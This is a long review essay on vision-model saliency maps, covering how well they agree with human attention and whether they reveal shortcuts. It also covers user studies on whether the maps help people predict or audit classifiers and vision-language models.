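Of all the networks compared, Swin agreed least with people when the maps were made with XRAI and most when they were made with Grad-CAM, even though the photographs and human data were the same.

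Morrison and colleagues overstate their results when they describe this as a reversal between CNNs and attention-based networks, because only one of the two transformers, Swin, showed it. CaiT stayed below both CNNs under Grad-CAM, and the transformers' average (0.18) was still slightly lower than the CNNs' (0.20). Swin's lead over ResNet-101 was also not statistically significant.

A likely reason is that Swin averages its final patch tokens before classifying, which suits Grad-CAM, while CaiT classifies from a CLS token. If so, the ranking partly reflects how well Grad-CAM's formula fits each network.

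### Accuracy and human agreement across many networks

Fel and colleagues made the best-known comparison between networks' accuracy and their agreement with people. They computed plain gradient maps for 84 networks trained on ImageNet, including CNNs, transformers and networks trained to resist small changes to the image. They scored each network by its maps' rank correlation with the ClickMe maps, divided by the ceiling of 0.66.

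DenseNet-121, a CNN of moderate accuracy, had the highest score, 38%. Agreement declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, about the same as BagNet-33, which is only 63% accurate. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Clicktionary maps. The trade-off also remained when they shrank the ClickMe comparison maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients doesn't fully explain it.

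Fel and colleagues then ran a test that did not use saliency maps from the networks. They showed 199 people photographs in which only part of the object was visible, starting with the areas that Clicktionary players had found most important. People had about half a second to decide whether the picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the object appeared. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people.

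This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because it compares behaviour. It also shows that the map scores are only loosely related to behaviour. Across the ordinary networks, agreement with ClickMe maps correlated with human-like performance on this test at 0.51. For Clicktionary maps the correlation was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though those maps determined what the test revealed.

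To counter the trade-off, Fel and colleagues devised the neural harmonizer, a training procedure that adds human maps to ordinary classification. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, it minimises

L = L_class + λ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(G))⁺ − z(P_i(H))⁺‖²

Here G is the network's gradient map, H is the ClickMe map, and λ sets the weight given to matching them. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to scale i, so the two maps have to match at several levels of detail but not pixel by pixel. The function z gives every map the same mean and spread, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean. The network's map can therefore differ from the human map in the parts people considered unimportant, as long as its values there stay below average.

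With this training, a ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Because the training rewarded agreement, the rise by itself is little evidence of sounder reasoning. The harmonised ViT also became much more like people on the test with partly visible objects, which is more informative because the training didn't reward human-like performance there.

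With attention rollout, however, the correlation between the ViT's maps and the ClickMe maps barely changed, from 0.39 before harmonising to 0.38 after. Fel and colleagues infer that the training changed how the network uses visual information but not where it directs its attention. Judged by rollout maps alone, the training would have appeared to make no difference.

The rollout figures also give reason to doubt that the trade-off holds for other saliency methods. The ordinary ViT's gradient map reached 29% of the human ceiling. Its rollout map had a correlation of 0.39 with the human data, which is slightly above the best of the 84 networks even before dividing by the ceiling. The trade-off is therefore a finding about gradient maps, and accurate transformers might score differently under another method.

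Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. About 30% of them were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet with more careful labels. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy at first, then dropped sharply. It peaked at an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The type of training data and the training procedure were related to agreement only among the less accurate networks.

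Adversarial training may have helped the peak network in a way that has little to do with strategy. It trains a network to keep its answer when someone slightly changes the pixels to fool it. This tends to make the network's output less sensitive to irrelevant pixels, and a gradient map shows that sensitivity. The peak network may therefore use the same parts of the object as the other networks but have a cleaner map.

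Linsley and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on saliency maps. They measured how well each network's internal values predicted the responses of neurons in a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. As networks became more accurate, these predictions also improved up to a point and then got worse. A flaw in gradient maps can't explain this result, so the most accurate networks probably process images less like primates than some earlier networks did.

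It is harder to say whether using different features from people makes the networks worse at the task. Linsley and colleagues point to networks that use backgrounds and watermarks, which would be shortcuts. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that the networks have found valid features that people don't use. Either would lower an agreement score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

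### Human-like maps without human data

Some networks' attention resembles human gaze without being trained on it. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, cite several studies that found this for DINO, a ViT trained without labels. Christian and colleagues cite another study in which attention resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not when the same architecture was trained on ordinary classification, so the resemblance can depend on training as well as architecture.

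Dallain and colleagues used DINO's attention to choose small square regions of an image, revealed them one after another, and recorded how well a classifier did with only those regions. The classifier did better with these regions than with regions chosen by programs built to predict human gaze. It used DINO's features, so the test favoured regions chosen with DINO's attention. That is still the relevant comparison for explaining DINO, and it suggests that the best prediction of where people look isn't the best guide to what the network can use.

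Vision-language models can produce something like a gaze map by answering a question. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares where such models predict people will look with where people actually look, both in searching for an object and in viewing a scene freely. The predictions matched human search even in scenes without the object, where a model can't succeed just by locating it. The order of the predicted fixations matched people's better in free viewing than in search. These maps are part of the model's output, so they show what it can predict about people. A model could predict human gaze well and still use other parts of the image for its own answers.

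## Whether looking at the right region means using the right evidence

Even if a saliency map passes every test of faithfulness and highlights the region a person would mark, it gives only one number per location, so it doesn't show which features at that location the network used.

BagNets are a good illustration because their maps need no approximation. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built these CNNs to process an image only in small patches, for instance 33 by 33 pixels. The network computes a class score for each patch separately and averages them to get the score for the whole image, so the patch scores show exactly how much each patch contributes. In ten randomly chosen test images, most of the evidence lay on or around the object, and little came from backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer.

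A BagNet looks sound when judged by its agreement with people, but it cannot use the arrangement of image patches. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels gives such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does. The map would highlight the wheels in both pictures. The network fails the test for understanding because its answer stays the same when the bicycle is taken apart. It still ranked the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

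Ordinary networks share this weakness to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to destroy the overall shape but keep local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the images much harder to recognize.

The maps for different species of bird can look almost identical, as they can for breeds of dog. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that the maps usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that people have to guess which feature the network used, and may guess wrong.

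### Texture and shape on the same cat

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture, which normally occur together. They gave a cat in a photograph the skin of an elephant but kept its shape, and ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

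They then trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network's answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

Suppose both versions of ResNet-50 correctly label an ordinary photograph of a cat. The fur and the outline are both on the cat, so a faithful map for either network should highlight the cat. A very detailed map might emphasise the outline for one network and the fur on the cat's flank for the other, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid would hide most of that difference.

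Burgert, Stoll and colleagues have since questioned whether CNNs rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), they argue that when two features conflict, the network's answer may show which one is more conspicuous rather than which one it needs in ordinary photographs. The elephant skin also covered the background, which favoured texture, and the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have favoured shape.

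Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of feature at a time from 800 photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear, it kept only 28%. With the same grid, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, a newer CNN, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%, and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape. But some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar look of a shuffled image, as in deletion tests.

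In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the original images. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The researchers built a replacement from 6,000 images with clearer shapes and textures, and they score shape and texture separately.

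Researchers still use the older test, but with more caution. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a shift towards shape on this test and describes it as a change in preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture, citing Burgert and colleagues.

The claim that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture is therefore in doubt, at least for ordinary photographs. The argument about saliency maps doesn't depend on that claim. The two versions of ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested reacted very differently to the loss of local shape, and local and global shape both lie on the object.

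### Shortcuts inside and outside the expected region

A network that uses the wrong feature of the right object may just recognise the object in an unusual way. Using the wrong feature is more worrying if that feature is a shortcut that will fail on new images.

Pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is a well-documented case. Doctors often drain the air through a tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the air. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) report in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that their classifier, unlike earlier ones, performs comparably with and without tubes.

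The tube lies inside the chest, often close to the trapped air, so a map centred there could look right whether the classifier had detected the tube or the air. Relying on the tube is a problem because patients who have one are already diagnosed. A classifier would be most useful for patients with an unnoticed pneumothorax, who have no tube.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses this shortcut as a test case. In its training data, 75% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, compared with 25% of the other images. A classifier that detected only drains would be right 75% of the time on such data. It would be right half the time on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and affected patients, and drains equally common in both groups. Measuring the effect of drains was possible only after someone suspected them. One of the two image collections, CheXpert, has no labels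 for drains, so the researchers trained a separate network to find them.

A shortcut outside the expected region is much easier to notice on a map. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a classifier that separated COVID-19 X-rays from others with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It used features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images. An attribution method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated the COVID-19 images as similar partly because they had the same kind of text printed on them. A viewer can tell printed text from lung tissue without medical knowledge.

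Some shortcuts rely on things that touch or overlap the object. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of it, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. An outline of the fish would exclude the fingers, but a box around it would include many of them. Whether a saliency map that highlights the fingers matches the human annotation therefore depends on whether the annotators drew an outline or a box.

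### How much an agreeing map is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the weight of this evidence. Let p be the probability, before looking at the map, that a model is sound. Let a be the chance that a sound model's map agrees with people, and b the chance that the map of a model with a shortcut does. If the map agrees, the probability that the model is sound becomes

P(sound | agreement) = p a / (p a + (1 − p) b)

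If p is 50%, a is 90%, and b is 70% because many shortcuts lie on the object, a map that agrees raises the estimate only slightly, from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. A map that disagrees lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, so disagreement is the stronger evidence here.

The table compares this with three other situations, all starting from 50%. The figures for the coloured square come from Bang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, and the others are illustrative.

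| Situation | Sound model's map agrees | Shortcut model's map agrees | Probability of soundness after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shortcuts lie on the object | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| The method marks the object whatever the model does | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The only shortcut is a coloured square in the corner | 69.9% | 4.8% | 94% | 24% |
| The image offers several valid cues | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |

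In the second row, the map carries no information. An attribution method that behaves like an edge detector comes close to this case on photographs with one prominent object, and no amount of agreement can make up for the missing information.

Looking at more images helps only to a limited extent, because a network tends to use the same shortcut across images, so its maps are not independent. If they were, ten agreeing maps in the first situation would raise the probability that the model is sound to about 92%. Suppose instead that two thirds of shortcut models use something on the object, and their maps agree with people 90% of the time, as a sound model's do. The other third use something elsewhere, and their maps agree 30% of the time, so the average is still 70%. With enough images, one can rule out the models whose shortcut is elsewhere, but the maps cannot distinguish the rest from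 sound models. The probability of soundness then levels off at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%.

Those who rely on agreement could reply that these proportions are invented, and that most harmful shortcuts may lie outside the object. If only a tenth of the shortcuts lay on the object, the limit would be 91% instead of 60%. This reply is fair for tasks where researchers know the likely shortcuts, but nobody knows the proportion for a network of unknown origin.

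### When disagreement means little

The last row of the table covers images where a sound model has several good ways to reach the answer. For these images, disagreement lowers the estimate only to 45%.

GLIMPSE (Shen, 2025) is an attribution method that weights attention by gradients and combines the maps for all the words in an answer. Shen gives two examples from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. One question asked what type of tennis court was in a photograph. People focused on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered "clay". Another asked whether some rowers were going forward or backward. People looked at the boat, while the map highlighted the oars and the splash, and the model was again correct. The agreement scores between people's attention and the model's map were negative for both images, yet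 the court surface is arguably better evidence of the type of court than the player.

Shen concludes that disagreement with people doesn't show that a model's evidence is invalid. The examples support this only if the maps are faithful, and Shen's deletion and insertion tests raise some doubt about that. GLIMPSE did better than the other attribution methods but worse than the human maps. When Shen restored the top 30% of patches to a blurred image, the normalised score was 0.42 with GLIMPSE's ranking and 0.50 with people's. On average, the places people marked affected the model's output at least as much as those GLIMPSE marked, so some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in GLIMPSE's maps. Covering the player and then the court lines in the tennis photograph would show which of them the model's output depended on.

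In other examples, the disagreement came with a wrong answer. When asked which sex uses a restroom, the model said it was unisex. The urinal indicated the correct answer, "male", but the model's map highlighted the sinks instead. When asked about the light source in a room, the model named the ceiling lamp, and its map largely missed the sunlit window.

Disagreement is therefore more informative when the answer depends on one part of the image, such as a printed number or a small fracture. It means less when several parts of the image give the same answer, or when people were only looking around the image. It also means less if the attribution method is noisy, because a sound model's map will then often differ by chance.

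### Right region, wrong answer

If highlighting the right region meant using the right evidence, wrong answers would mostly occur when the model missed the region. Studies of vision-language models have tested this using attention weights, which don't always reflect what a model's answer depends on.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, found support for the link between region and answer. They gave seven models 1,450 questions about text in photographs, each with a box around the relevant area. For each attention head, they computed

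ratio = average attention to a patch in the box / average attention to a patch anywhere in the image

A ratio of 1 means the head doesn't favour the relevant area. In all the models, the ratio averaged over the heads was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered both the ratio and accuracy, compared with prompts for a direct answer. Prompts that guided the model to the relevant region raised both.

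A model's total attention to the image is a poor substitute for this ratio. Peng and colleagues found that more attention to the image generally goes with more scattered attention, except in the heads that concentrated on the relevant area.

A correlation between focus and accuracy doesn't show that focus causes accuracy. Small or blurred lettering, for instance, could make text harder both to locate and to read. An intervention by Peng and colleagues provides better evidence. When they strengthened certain heads' attention to regions relevant to the question, benchmark scores rose by 1 to 6 points.

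*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention to patches inside and outside the area that people had marked as the evidence for each question. In the deeper layers, the marked patches received much more attention per patch than the others, even when the model answered wrongly. This is compatible with the results of Peng and colleagues. If marked patches received three times as much attention as the others for correct answers and twice as much for wrong ones, attention would be more focused for correct answers, but a map would highlight the right area in both cases.

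Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that what a model has learned from text can override what is in the image. In one of their examples, a model attended to the right area but connected the brand name "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

They also tried using the attention to improve the models' answers. They chose the layers whose attention best matched the human marks on a sample of about 100 questions. For each new image, they averaged those layers' attention, smoothed it and used it to darken the less-attended areas to as little as half their brightness. The model then answered from the altered image. Across eight models and four collections of questions about text and documents, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The largest rise was from 38.5% to 49.6%, for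 the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* reports a similar finding, and its method crops the image to the attended area instead of darkening the rest.

Liu, Chen and colleagues take the gains as a sign that models already hold reliable evidence and fail to use it, but the experiment can't show this for half of the models. Technical problems prevented the researchers from extracting attention from the two LLaVA-NeXT and two InternVL3.5 models, so they used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to darken the images for those models. The gain averaged 5.8 points for these four models and 5.5 for the four that used their own attention. The highlighted areas clearly helped, but a model can benefit from a highlight without having found the area itself.

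Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, separated the content of the image from the wording of the question. They wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with both questions in a pair about the same image. One asks directly about what is visible, and the other contains something misleading. For a photograph of a dog, the first might ask what animal it is, and the second might ask what the cat is doing. They then measured how often a model that answered the direct question correctly failed the misleading one:

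misleading rate = pairs with only the direct question right / all pairs with the direct question right

Among 15 models from 2024 or earlier, the rate ranged from 18.5% for the largest Llama 3.2 model to 62.3% for VILA1.5-13B. GPT-4o's rate was 19.5%. Each question had four options, so some correct answers to direct questions were lucky guesses, which inflates the rate for weak models. But many of the better models' errors must have come from how they handled the question, since they could answer a direct question about the same picture.

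The same paper also found that attention from the question to the image in LLaVA 1.6 was lower when the question was misleading. The paper measured attention to the image as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether the model was attending to the wrong part of it.

### Editing the object

Researchers can avoid having to interpret attention by changing the object itself and recording the model's answer. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They used only questions about objects that were present, so the correct answer for the original image was always "yes".

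The researchers altered each photograph in three ways: blacking out the object's exact pixels, blacking out a whole box around it, and having an image generator replace it with something unrelated. After a replacement, the right answer is "no". The table shows the share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
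| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | not reported |

Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene may be enough for a model to keep answering "yes" when the object is blacked out. But a baseball glove blacked out along its exact shape keeps its outline, so a person might also say "yes". The box removes the outline but still leaves a suspicious gap where a glove would make sense.

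In the cleaner test, which replaced the object with something else, the share of "yes" answers fell by at least a third for every model and by about two thirds for the three Qwen models, so the object clearly mattered. But between 27% and 63% of the answers were still "yes".

These remaining answers are too common to be ordinary false alarms. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, and the models' overall accuracy on the unaltered benchmark is 94–98%, which implies that they wrongly report an absent object about 1–9% of the time. The scene probably explains much of the difference, since a baseball field makes a glove likely. Some replacements may also have been imperfect or left a second glove elsewhere in the photograph.

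Lan and colleagues also measured the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". This difference shrank after all three edits, though the answer often stayed the same. Such tests should therefore record the log-probabilities as well as the answers.

The study didn't compare the answers with saliency maps, but the two would complement each other. If a map highlights the glove and the score drops sharply when a shoe replaces it, the model needed something about the glove. If the score barely changes, either the map is wrong or the model was using something the glove and the shoe share.

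### Changing one feature at a time

Replacing an object changes all its features at once, so it can't show which of them the model used. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Giving the cat an elephant's skin was an early attempt at this, and its critics mostly object that the edit changed too much besides the skin.

The chest drain example would need four kinds of X-ray: trapped air with a drain, trapped air alone, a drain alone, and neither. Suppose a classifier's average scores for "pneumothorax" are as follows.

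| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped air | 6 | 2 |
| No trapped air | 5 | 1 |

Adding air raises the score by 1, and adding a drain raises it by 4. This classifier relies mainly on the drain, even though its maps for the two kinds of image with a drain might both highlight the expected part of the chest. Real X-rays of all four kinds are best, because editing can leave traces in an image. A full set can be hard to find, since a drain without a pneumothorax is less common. When choosing images from CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* prioritized those in which the drain and the condition didn't occur together.

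Concept-based attribution looks for the feature inside the network instead. The user collects example images of a concept, such as spots, and finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes them from other images. The method then estimates how much that pattern contributed to a class score. When a CNN labelled an ox "dalmatian", *Visual-TCAV* (2024) attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". An ordinary saliency map could have shown that the network relied on the ox's body, but a viewer would have had to guess that the spots were the reason.

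These estimates cover only the concepts the user thinks of, so "chest drain" gets no score unless someone proposes it. The pattern for "spotted" may also include other features the example images share, such as short fur. A concept score therefore needs checking against the model, like any other attribution, for instance by painting out the ox's spots and seeing whether the "dalmatian" score falls by about half.

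Building a model to work with concepts doesn't prevent shortcuts either. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) tested a model that first breaks a scene down into objects and their properties, and found that it could learn accidental patterns in the training data. But because the model represented properties explicitly, a person could correct it with a general rule about which ones to ignore. A correction drawn on a heatmap can only mark a place to ignore, so it doesn't help when the shortcut and the real evidence are in the same place.

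## Whether saliency maps help people predict a model's behaviour

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tests whether saliency maps help people understand a model well enough to predict its answers. Participants study images with the model's answers and saliency maps, then predict its answers to new images shown without maps.

Hiding the maps in the second stage matters because a map can reveal the model's prediction. If an attribution method drew a tick for one class and a cross for the other, people could predict the model's answers perfectly without learning anything about the model. Participants also have to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong, so knowing the right label isn't enough.

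The score compares people who studied with maps to people who studied without them:

Utility = accuracy of predictions after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps

A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online, in three settings:

- **Finding a bias.** A network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images shown.
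- **Learning an unfamiliar strategy.** A network told apart the leaves of two plant families that differ in details such as the veins and the leaf edge, and not in overall shape.
- **Understanding failures.** ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong.

In each of three rounds, each person studied five images and made predictions for seven. One group in each setting saw a control map, which marks the eye-catching parts of a picture without using the network. The table gives Utility scores over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

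| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped most with the husky and wolf pictures. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the network's answers, while people who had studied without maps predicted 63%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The gains on the leaf pictures were smaller, and they were statistically significant only for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. No method helped people predict the network's answers on the fox pictures.

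Maps with better scores on the deletion test were, if anything, slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues found a stronger relationship with visual similarity. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped, as one would expect if people also need to know which features the network used in those regions. But with only three tasks, it is hard to tell whether this explains the results or whether other differences between the tasks do.

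### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People often want a map to help them decide whether to accept a model's answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, with 950 participants across 19 small studies. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if half of the predictions were correct, only about 52% of the ones participants accepted would be correct.

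In a harder version, participants saw maps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps therefore didn't help when users would most need to overrule the network.

Kim and colleagues also tested BagNets, whose maps are exact, so anyone who could add up the evidence in the four maps would know the network's answer. Participants identified that answer 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. They made errors because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar, not because the attribution method was inaccurate, so even a perfectly faithful map may not help a person predict the model.

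The participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a Grad-CAM map. Others saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier, and others saw three training images of the predicted class that resembled the photograph. The table shows how often people were right.

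| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. These scores are also less impressive than they look. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images in the pool, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time.

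The pool was deliberately difficult, and a third of it consisted of images altered to fool the network, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered images in their natural proportions. On these everyday images, accepting the network's labels above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap did better, at up to 88.8%. But the heatmap that ignores the classifier also helped, so some of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from teaching them about the network.

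*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted three kinds of saliency map about equally, although they estimated a model's accuracy better with some than with others. For each of 12 classes, 166 graduates in computing and related subjects studied three maps and estimated how accurate ResNet-50 was on that class. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points in the group shown Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME, which hides parts of the image and records the change in output. Satisfaction was also about the same in all three groups. Guided backpropagation, which failed the weight test on ordinary photographs, scored best on four of seven automatic measures. The study had no group without maps, so it shows that Grad-CAM was better than the other two methods, but not that it was better than no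 maps.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps help people notice a model's shortcuts when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which they had added to the images of one class. Then 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

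Without a warning, participants who saw only the predictions gave both the sound and the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound classifier a median of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3, with or without a warning. Only the participants who received both a warning and scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself, clearly rejected the flawed classifier, giving it a median of 2.

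Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the maps, which did lower people's opinion of the classifier that deserved it. But a rating in the middle of the scale is unlikely to stop anyone from using that classifier.

They also found that maps can highlight a shortcut that the network ignores. They scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, with 1 meaning identical. On dog pictures with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for a network that ignored it, so a viewer could not tell from a highlighted tag which network depended on it. On X-rays of hands, the maps scored higher for the network that used the shortcut, but not by much (0.65 versus 0.56).

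Whether people find the tag also depends on which images they inspect, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, because it is a quality of the background rather than an object in a particular place.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts if one compares the explanations of sound and flawed models. But a developer with a single model of unknown quality has no sound model to compare it with.

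### The pattern across 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared results with and without maps, 55% found that the maps helped, 30% found that they hurt and 70% found no effect. These percentages total more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. They are a rough guide at best, because they ignore how large the effects were and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

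How much saliency maps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a bug. In interviews, developers who use maps for this in their work also said they were helpful. Maps did not help people understand why a model confuses similar classes, but they could teach people to tell similar categories apart when used as feedback during their training.

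Saliency maps tended to help people judge the model when it was wrong, but they helped people classify images themselves only when the model was right. In several studies, maps also made people more likely to agree with the model without making them more accurate.

Together with the husky and fox results, this supports the limited claim that maps can reveal a shortcut located in a particular part of the image, such as a snowy background, particularly to someone who knows what would be suspicious. But Müller cites an experiment in which people using maps could not always tell whether a model relied on the picture or on a caption printed in it.

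Most of this evidence also comes from CNNs. ResNets were the most common networks in the review, followed by VGG and Inception, and 57% of the studies used Grad-CAM. The benefits may not carry over to ViTs, where Grad-CAM is computed differently.

### Trials with clinicians

In Müller's review, saliency maps usually did not help medical experts classify images. Some newer trials had better results, but they often used other kinds of explanation.

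In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees. Each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice, and annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice.

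In the version that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who was right 80% of the time unaided, this would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the comparison is with reading the scan without any AI, so the gain includes the effect of the prediction itself. The estimate also excludes the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong. A system can annotate a suspected finding without using an attribution method, so the result is evidence for marking the bleeding rather than for Grad-CAM.

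*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that names the features behind its diagnosis in text and marks their regions. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their own diagnoses, but neither trust nor confidence makes a diagnosis more accurate. A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reports a gain in accuracy. The explanations in the follow-up also name features, which a plain heatmap doesn't do.

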